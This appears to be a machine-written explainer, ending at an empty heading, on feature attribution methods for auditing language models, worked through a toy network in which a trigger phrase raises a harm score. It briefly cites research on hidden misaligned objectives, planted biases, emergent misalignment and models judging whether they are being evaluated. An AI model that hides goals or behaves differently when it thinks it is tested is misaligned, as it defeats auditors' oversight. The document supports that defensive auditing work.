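# Feature attribution methods for explaining neural network behaviour in safety audits

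## What an attribution score is and what a safety audit wants from it

Feature attribution methods trace a neural network's output back to what produced it. In safety work, the user is often an auditor who has a harmful output, such as a chatbot's reply with instructions it should have withheld, and wants to know which part of the prompt or the model caused it. The method gives each feature, component or weight it examines an attribution score, which is a number for how much it contributed to that output. For inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the task as dividing the credit or blame for a single prediction among its features.

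Researchers developed many of these techniques in the 2010s for image classifiers, where they could overlay the scores on the picture as a heatmap. Alignment audits of language models are more recent. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Marks and colleagues introduced the alignment audit in 2025 as a systematic investigation into whether a model that seems to behave well is pursuing hidden, misaligned objectives. Such an auditor may have no harmful output to start from, which greatly affects what the scores can do.

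Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is the change in the prediction when someone changes a feature. Most attribution methods, including all the gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state. A score can therefore suggest which features to test, but the auditor still has to change those features and run the model again to find out whether they caused the prediction.

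### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input.

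A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for each token that could come next. The logits are then converted into probabilities. Attribution methods explain a single number, often one token's logit. The gradient is the list of rates at which that number changes when each input changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates, which is a large part of the gradient's appeal.

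Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can look at one and read off the right attribution. The example network has two inputs:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3a - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5b)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of a trigger phrase in the prompt, $b$ is the strength of a topic word, and $y$ is a harm score, which you can think of as the logit of a harmful reply. At $a = b = 1$ the three neurons have activations 3, 2 and 0.5, so $y = 3 - 2 + 0.5 = 1.5$. At $a = b = 0$ all three activations are zero, so $y = 0$. This empty input is the baseline, the reference against which the auditor measures a contribution. Choosing a baseline for a real prompt is much harder than this example suggests.

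The second neuron stays at zero until $a$ passes one third, after which subtracting it cancels every further rise in the first. Strengthening a faint trigger therefore raises the harm score, but strengthening a strong trigger does not change it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses an even smaller network with the same property, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, to expose a weakness in gradient scores. Its output rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The example network here has the same purpose but adds a second input.

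An auditor could score several sorts of thing in this network:

- **Input features**, here $a$ and $b$. In a language model these are usually the tokens of the prompt.
- **Internal activations**, here the values 3, 2 and 0.5 that the neurons take at $a = b = 1$. In a language model the auditor may score neurons, whole layers or other components.
- **Weights**, here the 3, 3 and 0.5 applied to the inputs and the 1, −1 and 1 that combine the neurons into $y$. Scoring these, or the changes that training made to them, is weight attribution.

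The choice of what to score depends on what the auditor intends to do next. A developer can use token scores to identify which prompts to worry about, but not which part of the model to repair. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), who name alignment auditing as one motive for their work, applied one method both to activations and to the weight changes from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In one chat model, they found that resetting 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove a trained behaviour while keeping the model's capabilities.

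Training data can receive scores too. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring inputs, components and training examples all use the same few techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations) and differ mainly in what they score. *TAME* (2026) scores individual tokens in training responses rather than whole examples. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as flawed medical advice, changes a model's behaviour far outside that subject. A score for a whole example cannot show which of its tokens contribute to this effect.

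### Sensitivity and contribution

The question "How important was this feature?" has at least two reasonable readings, which can give opposite answers. One is sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the feature changed a little. The other is contribution, or how much of the output is due to the feature as it stands. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less of a car, whereas contribution concerns what makes it a car at all.

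Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, give an example that fits on two lines. Take

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \sin(x_1) + \cos(x_2)$$

at the point $(0, 0)$, where $F = 0 + 1 = 1$. The sensitivities are the partial derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} = \cos(0) = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2} = -\sin(0) = 0.$$

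By this measure only $x_1$ matters. But $\sin(0)$ supplies 0 of the output and $\cos(0)$ supplies 1, so by contribution only $x_2$ matters. Both calculations are correct. (The contributions here are just the terms of the sum. If one took $(0, 0)$ itself as the baseline, input and baseline would coincide and both contributions would be zero, so "contribution" always carries an unstated "compared with what?")

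Sensitivities and contributions also have different units, as Mamalakis and colleagues point out. A sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, while a contribution is an amount of output. If someone rescales an input from metres to centimetres and adjusts the network to match, the sensitivity falls by a factor of a hundred and the contribution doesn't change. To test attribution methods, the same researchers built images for which they knew the true contributions. They warn that plain gradient scores are not directly comparable with that ground truth, because gradients measure sensitivity.

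A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. For such a model, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) note in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that sensitivity analysis returns the size of the weight $w$ (or its square) whatever the input $x$ is, while the feature's contribution is the product $xw$, which is zero if the feature is absent. They illustrate the consequence with a photograph of a scooter, in which patches of empty street received high sensitivity scores. The street was not evidence of a scooter, but painting motorbike-like shapes there would have raised the classifier's score.

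Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same pattern in tabular data. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 instances of a known formula,

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise},$$

and computed scores for 1,000 test cases. The gradient method gave $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ scores close to 1 throughout. Yet $X_4$ is a yes-or-no variable that equals zero in about 60% of cases, and in those cases it adds nothing to $Y$. The gradient had recovered the slope of the formula, accurately, and the slope is the same in every case.

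I would not conclude from this that sensitivity is the inferior quantity, and Mamalakis and colleagues call the two equally valuable.

Auditors want sensitivities when checking how easily a small edit to a prompt could defeat a safeguard, but contributions when explaining a harmful reply already on file. In the second case, a list of the most sensitive tokens may mislead them by highlighting tokens that contributed little to the reply.

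### Two families of method

A sensitivity-based method scores a feature by how much the output changes when the feature changes. It can use derivatives to measure the effect of an infinitesimal change, or the auditor can remove the feature entirely and run the model again. A weight-based method divides the output among the inputs by passing it back along the connection weights, layer by layer, under a fixed rule. The best-known example is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Montavon and colleagues compare it to current in an electrical circuit, because each neuron passes on to the layer below exactly as much as it receives from the layer above, so the input shares add up to the output.

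The names describe how a method computes its scores, but they don't determine what the scores measure. Removing a feature and recording the drop in the output is a sensitivity-based procedure, but the result is in units of output, like a contribution. Integrated Gradients also uses derivatives to compute contributions, by averaging gradients along a path from the baseline to the input and multiplying by the distance travelled. "Weight-based" methods such as LRP, which use the weights to score the inputs, are easy to confuse with weight attribution, which scores the weights themselves.

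Both labels are only descriptive, and authors draw the line in different places. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, carry out sensitivity analysis with partial derivatives alone. An older method called connection weights, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) traces to Olden and colleagues in 2004, multiplies the weights along every path from an input to the output and adds up the products. It ignores biases and activation functions, so each input variable gets one score for the whole model, whatever the prompt or picture. That is "weight-based" in a stricter sense than LRP, which also uses the activations from the particular run. Recent groupings disagree even about the three methods named most often:

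| Grouping | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two families above | sensitivity-based | sensitivity-based | weight-based |
| Mamalakis and colleagues | sensitivity | attribution | attribution |
| Koenen and Wright | prediction-sensitive | reference-based | fixed-reference |
| Sarpong and Commey | gradient/backpropagation | path-based | gradient/backpropagation |

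Mamalakis and colleagues group methods by the quantity they output, while Koenen and Wright group them largely by what each method measures an effect against. Koenen and Wright put LRP beside gradient-times-input partly because the simplest LRP rule gives identical scores to it on ReLU networks, so the two families overlap mathematically. The division is still useful to an auditor because the families need different access to the model and tend to fail in different ways.

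### Three uses in an audit

The most modest use is to explain one known incident. The auditor has the prompt, the output and the model, and wants to know how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output. In the example network, this means explaining the output of 1.5 at $a = b = 1$. The auditor needs scores for this input against a stated baseline, and a re-run with the high-scoring parts changed to see whether the harmful output goes away. Even a very good explanation covers only that prompt, and doesn't show whether the trigger phrase would have the same effect in other prompts.

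To check a suspected cause, such as a developer's belief that the trigger phrase raises the harm score, an auditor needs many pairs of prompts that differ only in the phrase, because the claim covers a whole class of prompts. The auditor should also state beforehand what difference in the score would count. This comparison measures the causal effect directly, and attribution scores are secondary to it. They help most when there are too many suspected causes to test one by one, or when the suspected cause is a component inside the model. A low attribution score alone does not rule out a cause. In the sine and cosine example, $x_2$ has a sensitivity of zero but supplies the entire output.

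Searching for an unknown fault is the hardest case, and the one the alignment audit was meant for. The auditor has no harmful output to explain and no specific suspicion to test. Scores over prompt tokens cover only the prompts somebody thought to try, so a trigger phrase that nobody has typed gets no score. Theorems also limit what some kinds of score can reveal about how a model would respond to a changed input. If a search finds nothing, the model may be sound or the search may be too weak to find the fault. The auditor therefore needs a track record for the search procedure on models with known, deliberately planted faults.

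*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes such a test on models with planted biases in clinical tasks. An AI auditing agent had 15 turns and 40,000 tokens of its own output to question each model, and could use two turns to consult a tool that reads the model's internals. A separate language model graded from 1 to 5 how well the agent's description matched the true bias. When the agent worked from conversation alone, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model stated its bias, and the pattern was similar when it had tools. Success on models that often state their biases is therefore weak evidence that the agent could find a fault the model never mentions.

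## State what is being explained

An image classifier produces one output, so "explain the output" has a fairly clear meaning. A chatbot produces its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An auditor who asks what caused a harmful reply could be asking about one word or the whole reply, and may or may not count the model's earlier words as causes. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for such models have no fixed meaning until someone settles both questions.

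The Attribution Contract is Nguyen's name for the full set of decisions. It has five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the score, meaning the number to explain, such as a token's logit or its probability
- the conditioning, or what stays fixed (a fixed token remains in the input at its real value, but the method doesn't vary it or give it credit)
- the output, which may be one token or a longer passage
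- the process by which the model generates text, usually left to right, though diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over repeated passes
- the eligible features, which are the ones that may receive credit

### One harmful reply under three settings

For text generated token by token, Nguyen describes three settings. Local next-token attribution explains one token and credits both the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Prompt-conditioned attribution explains the same token but holds the generated tokens fixed, so only the prompt receives credit. Span-level attribution explains a whole passage by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and it also credits only the prompt.

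A small extension of the example network shows how much this matters. Let its output $y$ be the logit for opening the reply with "Sure", and let the logit for opening with "Sorry" be $r = 0.25 + 0.5b$. The model opens with whichever is larger. Write $g = 1$ if it opened with "Sure" and $g = 0$ if not, and let the score of a harmful second word be

$$h = 2g + 0.5b.$$

At $a = b = 1$ we have $y = 1.5$ and $r = 0.75$, so the model opens with "Sure" and $h = 2.5$. The trigger phrase $a$ doesn't appear in the formula for $h$ at all. It affects the harmful word only by getting the model to open with "Sure". Measured against a baseline of zero for everything eligible, the scores are:

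| Setting | Quantity explained | Trigger $a$ | Topic word $b$ | Generated "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $h$ | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Prompt-conditioned | $h$, with "Sure" fixed | 0 | 0.5 | not eligible |
| Span-level | $y + h$, with "Sure" fixed | 1 | 1 | not eligible |

(The span-level row adds raw scores instead of log-probabilities, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

Suppose the auditor deletes the trigger and lets the model answer again. Then $y$ drops to 0.5, the model opens with "Sorry", and $h$ falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The trigger was responsible for most of the harmful word's score, yet both settings that explain this word alone give the trigger zero. Those zeros are calculated correctly, but they don't describe what would have happened without the trigger. The span-level score doesn't either, because it measures how well the prompt supports the reply as written. Nguyen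 therefore says that a test of span-level scores should change the prompt and re-score the original reply, since generating a new reply tests something different.

### The self-attribution fallacy

An auditor who saw only the local next-token scores would find 80% of the credit on the model's own word "Sure" and might conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. In his example, a model invents a fact while summarising a document. Most of the credit for the invented word goes to the words just before it in the summary, so the developer concludes that the document did not contribute to the error. The developer may then change how the model generates text, when the fault was in how it handled a passage of the document.

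Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words receive by running OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The model gave answers of up to 16 tokens, and he applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token with an all-zero baseline. On average, the model's earlier tokens received 29% of the credit (ignoring signs), the question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, received 10%. The other 36% went to chat-formatting tokens, much of it to a marker at the start of the sequence that carries no content. A long harmful reply has many more generated tokens that could receive credit than these short factual answers, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they would receive.

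Holding the generated tokens fixed removes their 29%, but it doesn't recover influence that passed through them. In the example above, the trigger also gets zero under the prompt-conditioned setting. Nguyen acknowledges in a footnote that the scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier tokens, not to the model's total behaviour at that step.

Walker and Ewetz (2025) made a closely related criticism before Nguyen in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. They argue that existing methods add up the prompt's direct influence on each generated token but discard the influence of generated tokens on one another. Their method, CAGE, includes both. For each generated token, it scores all earlier tokens, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then passes credit back through the generated tokens until all of it reaches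 the prompt.

In the two-word reply, "Sure" gets 0.8 of the credit for the harmful word and the topic word gets 0.2. Two thirds of the credit for "Sure" goes to the trigger and one third to the topic word. CAGE therefore gives the trigger $0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.53$, up from zero, and the topic word $0.2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.47$.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, it spread credit over the relevant sentences better than simple summation in 17 of 20 comparisons. When they deleted prompt sentences in order of credit, CAGE's order lowered the probability of the original output faster in every comparison they tabulated. These results are encouraging, but setting negative scores to zero is awkward for a safety audit. If a system-prompt instruction made the harmful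 reply less likely, its score is negative, and an auditor would want to know about that effect. Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can carry useful information, but say that passing them through the graph makes the totals unstable.

### Changing one choice at a time

The choices affect which prompt tokens rank highest and how much credit they get. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, the new ranking of prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On average, only 56% of the top five tokens stayed in the top five.

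Changing the score had a similar effect. The rankings for a token's logit and for its log-probability correlated at 0.57, those for the logit and the probability at 0.62, and those for the log-probability and the probability at 0.47. This may seem odd, since a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. For token $t$ with logit $z_t$, the log-probability is

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

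A prompt word that raises every logit by the same amount receives attribution when the auditor explains the target token's logit, $z_t$, but not when the auditor explains the token's log-probability, $\log p_t$. The gradient of the probability $p_t$ is the gradient of $\log p_t$ multiplied by $p_t$, so at any single input the two gradients give the same ranking of features. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path on which $p_t$ varies, so its rankings for $p_t$ and $\log p_t$ can differ.

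An attribution can explain the logit of a chosen word, the whole distribution over next words, or the model's confidence, and *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers a separate score for each. For a harmful reply, the chosen word is usually the natural target. The whole distribution is better when many wordings would have been equally harmful, because the word the model happened to produce is then rather arbitrary.

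Some of the disagreement in Nguyen's rankings may be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients works badly on OLMoE, the model he used. The method's scores should sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so some of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router reselects experts at each point on the path from the baseline to the input, the output can jump when the selection changes. Gradients don't capture these jumps, so the scores can fail to add up to the full difference.

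Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference, as a percentage of that difference, on 60 of the questions:

| Points along the path | Router chooses again at each point | Router's real choice held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With the router choosing again, the median gap was 56% at 20 points. The gap grew before it shrank, so an auditor can't rely on more computation alone to remove it. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved in much the same way in pilot runs. Holding the routing fixed helps a lot, but it slightly changes what is being explained, because the scores then describe a model that can't switch experts when the prompt changes.

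The ranking can still be useful when the gap is large. For 91% of the generated tokens Nguyen tested, removing tokens in the order of their scores damaged the prediction more than removing them in random order, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. An auditor needs completeness to claim that "this phrase accounts for 40% of the harm score", but not to make a shortlist of phrases to test.

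### Compared with what?

The baseline decides what counts as the absence of a feature. Suppose that half of all prompts contain the trigger at full strength and half don't contain it, and that the same holds, independently, for the topic word. Here are the contributions to $y$ in the example network at $a = b = 1$:

| Baseline | $y$ at baseline | Trigger $a$ | Topic word $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
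| Average input, $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Each kind of prompt in turn, results averaged | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Same prompt without the trigger, $(0, 1)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the two contributions add up to the difference between 1.5 and the output at the baseline, so all four are complete. The trigger gets no credit when the baseline is the average input, because $a = 0.5$ is already past the point where the trigger stops making a difference. No real prompt has half a trigger, so the model would never receive this baseline as an input. Averaging the results over real prompts avoids the problem.

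Choosing a baseline is harder for language models, because a token enters the model as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and no embedding obviously means "nothing here". For RoBERTa, an older model that reads whole sentences, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options: zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token, and the mean of all the input embeddings. The mask token is a reasonable choice for a model trained to fill in masked words, but most chatbots have not been trained to do this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models which generate text from left to right never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so these baselines put the model in a state it has never been in.

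A baseline value used to represent a missing feature can also be a real value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observed that a black pixel standing for "missing" is the same input to the model as a pixel that is simply black. Avoiding methods with an explicit baseline doesn't solve this, since the same paper shows that gradient-times-input and LRP can be read as implicitly using a zero baseline. How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the data. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared baselines for four attribution methods on tabular data and found that the choice could dramatically affect how well the scores identified informative features.

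For medical data, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) favours a counterfactual baseline, meaning a realistic version of the same patient's data without the disease. The equivalent in an audit is the same prompt with the suspected phrase replaced by something innocuous. This is usually the best baseline for checking a suspected cause, since a user could have typed either prompt. But the auditor has to suspect the phrase already, and everything the two prompts share gets an attribution of zero, as the topic word does in the last row of the table.

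*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of the whole response given the prompt with its average probability over all possible replacements for one prompt token, rather than choosing a single replacement. The average gives more weight to replacements that fit the surrounding text better. The auditor doesn't need to suspect anything in advance, but the exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it includes a term for every token in the vocabulary.

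Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object both to the dependence on a baseline and to gradients themselves. They point out that a gradient can be zero where a larger change to the input would still alter the output. They also say that methods developed for models that read a whole text at once often work poorly on models that generate text. HETA scores a prompt token by multiplying the strength of its attention paths to the target token by a weighted sum of curvature (how fast the gradient changes) and how much masking the token changes the model's prediction.

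The objection to gradients is correct, but using curvature does not always solve the problem. At $a = 1$ in the example network, both the slope and the curvature with respect to the trigger are zero. Only the masking part could detect the trigger, and masking a token means replacing it with something, which again requires choosing a baseline.

HETA beat nine other methods in all of Pramanik and colleagues' main comparisons, often by a factor of four or more. I am cautious about the size of these margins because several of the tests perturb the input and measure the change in the prediction, which is close to what HETA's masking part already computes. Also, they report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA on their own dataset, but the measure, as they define it, subtracts one share of the total credit from another, so it can't exceed 1 for a method without negative scores. The criticism of gradients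 doesn't depend on these figures. Nguyen regards that criticism as a dispute about how to answer the local next-token question, whereas CAGE changes which features may receive credit.

### Why this reply and not a refusal?

Many words in a prompt help produce a harmful reply without explaining why it was harmful. They set the language, grammar and topic, which a refusal would also have depended on. Comparing the harmful completion with a harmless completion of the same prompt removes much of this shared contribution. In the example network, the topic word adds 0.5 to the logit of "Sure" and 0.5 to the logit of "Sorry". If the auditor explains $y - r$ instead of $y$, the topic word's attribution falls to zero and the trigger's stays at 1.

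The comparison also settles one of the choices described above. The term that turns logits into log-probabilities is the same for every token, so it cancels:

$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f.$$

An auditor who explains the difference between a model's outputs for two tokens gets the same attribution scores from logits as from log-probabilities. For a single token, Nguyen found that the two produced quite different rankings.

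*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this way of posing the question for language models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking", and an ordinary gradient method gave most of the credit to "from". That explains little beyond why the next word ends in "-ing". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" and not "crying", the credit went to "dog". With "walking" as the alternative, it went to "stop". They also tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar. Contrastive scores identified that word better overall, while ordinary scores didn't always beat random ones. OpenAI has since used paired completions to look for causes among a model's internal activations.

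As the "barking" example shows, the answer depends heavily on the alternative, and a suitable alternative is often hard to find. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the approach to mistakes that small open models made on standard benchmarks. They located the earliest wrong token in each answer and looked for a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1. Only 17% of failures on long agent tasks gave a usable pair, compared with about 20% on coding and on following instructions, and 41% on mathematics, the highest share. The approach may work more often on harmful replies when opening with "Sure" or "Sorry" determines whether the model complies, but harm that builds up over several paragraphs has no single token to replace.

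When a pair does exist, it can expose something the model ignored. Tan and colleagues describe a model with 0.6 billion parameters that used a comma in its reply even though the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted strongly against that choice, but its score showed no such effect. The score did show the effect in a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. An auditor could look for the same pattern when a safety instruction fails to prevent a harmful reply.

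### What to write down first

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) is a good example of a safety study that states its choices. It examines which parts of a prompt lead models to judge that they are being tested. The quantity explained is the difference between the logits of "Evaluation" and "Deployment" at the final position. The baseline is a zero embedding, and the path from it to the real input has 50 steps. The instructions wrapped around each test prompt receive no attribution because the researchers set the gradients for those instructions to zero.

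That last step differs slightly from holding the instructions fixed. If their embeddings also start from zero, the model receives weakened versions of them along most of the path, and the scores of the other tokens no longer account for the whole difference in output. Nguyen instead kept fixed tokens at their real embeddings throughout. Both procedures give the excluded tokens a score of zero, so a reader can't tell from the scores which one the researchers used.

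For a harmful reply, the auditor's record should contain at least the following before any computation starts:

- the exact prompt and reply, and the token or passage to explain
- the number to explain (a logit, a log-probability or a difference), with the harmless alternative if there is one
- which tokens may receive credit, and whether these include the model's own words and the formatting markers
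- what stays fixed, how the method keeps it fixed, and, for a mixture-of-experts model, whether that includes the routing
- the baseline, and why it is a fair stand-in for the absence of the suspected cause
- whether the follow-up test will re-score the original reply or generate a new one

Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attribution results, but an auditor needs to record these decisions much earlier. Nguyen's settings often produced top-five token lists that differed by two tokens. Someone who tries several settings before picking one can probably find a ranking that supports what they already believed.

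## Measure how the output responds to the input

Once the record is complete, the auditor can compute scores. Sensitivity-based methods that use gradients need access to the model's weights, while those that remove features need only a way to run the model on altered prompts and read the output value being explained.

### Gradients at a single point

The cheapest score is the gradient itself. For an output $f$ and a feature $x_i$, it is

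$$s_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Liu and colleagues timed one example on a single workstation GPU. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds, and the backward pass took only 0.027 because it computed gradients for the inputs but not the weights. The method assumes that the model behaves linearly around the prompt.

In the example network, that assumption hides the trigger. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and slope 0 when it is off. At $a = b = 1$ all three neurons are on, so

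$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = 3 - 3 = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial b} = 0.5.$$

Researchers call this flat response saturation. An auditor who looked only at the gradient would attribute the harm score of 1.5 to the topic word, which contributes 0.5, and conclude that the trigger had no effect, though it contributes the other 1.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, $s_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which adds almost no computation. For a linear model, this product is the feature's contribution to the output. It doesn't help here because the trigger's slope is zero, and the scores are still 0 and 0.5.

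SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $m$ copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}.$$

It takes $m$ forward and backward passes. Researchers designed it for image classifiers, whose gradients often vary erratically from pixel to pixel, and it assumes that the noisy copies are still reasonable inputs. Whether it detects a saturated feature depends on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise almost never pushes $a$ below one third, and the trigger scores about 0.001. At 0.5, it scores about 0.2. Neither score is close to 1, and the method gives the auditor no rule for choosing the standard deviation.

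### Axioms, and a path from the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan started from saturation in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They thought experiments could not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, so they set out properties any method should have and looked for one that had them.

Under their sensitivity axiom (which is narrower than sensitivity in general), if an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the example network. Only the trigger changes between $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and $y$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but the trigger's gradient score is zero.

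Gradients satisfy a second axiom, implementation invariance, which requires equal scores for any two networks that produce the same output on every input, even if the networks are built differently.

Integrated gradients satisfies both. Its path from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ is a straight line, and the score is

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

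In the example network with a zero baseline, the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope for the trigger is 3 until $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$, when the second neuron switches on and cancels it. The slope for the topic word is 0.5 throughout. So

$$s_a = 1 \times \left(3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0 \times \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 1, \qquad s_b = 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The scores add up to 1.5, as completeness requires. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and each point needs a forward and a backward pass. With 20 points, six fall on the steep part of the path and the trigger scores $6 \times 3 / 20 = 0.9$. With 100 points it scores 0.99. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points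 if it is off.

They also list further axioms. A feature that the function ignores should score zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models should be the same weighted sum of their separate scores (linearity). A theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only path methods satisfy these two axioms along with completeness and implementation invariance. Path methods integrate gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. Among single routes, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles.

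Averaging over several routes is also allowed and can give different scores, so that result does not prove that integrated gradients is the right answer. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. Shapley values, which average over routes that switch on one feature at a time, give each feature 0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. Complete, linear methods can also provably fail on simple questions about how a model would respond to a changed input.

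### Removing features outright

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = x'_i).$$

Occlusion needs no gradients, only one run of the model on the original input and one more for each feature. In the example network, removing the trigger lowers $y$ from 1.5 to 0.5, so the trigger scores 1. Removing the topic word lowers $y$ to 1, so the topic word scores 0.5. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows that, with a zero baseline, occlusion equals the feature's value times its average gradient as that feature alone goes from zero to its real value. Occlusion therefore avoids saturation for the same reason as integrated gradients. It assumes that removing a feature while keeping all the others reveals its effect.

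LIME removes many features at a time. It draws random masks $z$, in which $z_i = 1$ keeps feature $i$ and $z_i = 0$ removes it, runs the model on each masked input, and fits a linear formula to the results:

$$f(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

The fitted weights $w_i$ are the scores. Most versions count masks more heavily when they are closer to the original input. The method needs one run per mask, often several hundred in total, and assumes that the features' effects roughly add up. The example network has only four possible masks, with outputs of 0 (nothing kept), 1 (trigger only), 0.5 (topic word only) and 1.5 (both). A linear formula fits these exactly, with weights of 1 for the trigger and 0.5 for the topic word. A version of LIME that made only small changes to the input could miss the trigger, because its samples might all fall in the flat part of the function.

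The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The method adds features to an empty input one at a time and records how much each raises the output when it arrives. Since this depends on who is already there, it averages over every possible order. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, with $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are present,

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

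In the example network, the trigger contributes $1 - 0 = 1$ when it is added first and $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ when it is added second, for an average of 1. The topic word contributes 0.5 in either order. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for estimating these values.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes $2^n$ runs, which is over a million for 20 features. In practice people sample a few random orders, at about $n$ runs each. A chatbot may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so $v(S)$ has no fixed value. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes two ways to handle this. Storing one answer per subset preserves the guarantees of the Shapley value but makes the model look less random than it is, while averaging several answers takes more runs. An auditor can avoid the problem by scoring the probability of the original reply instead of generating a new one.

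### Two causes that are each enough

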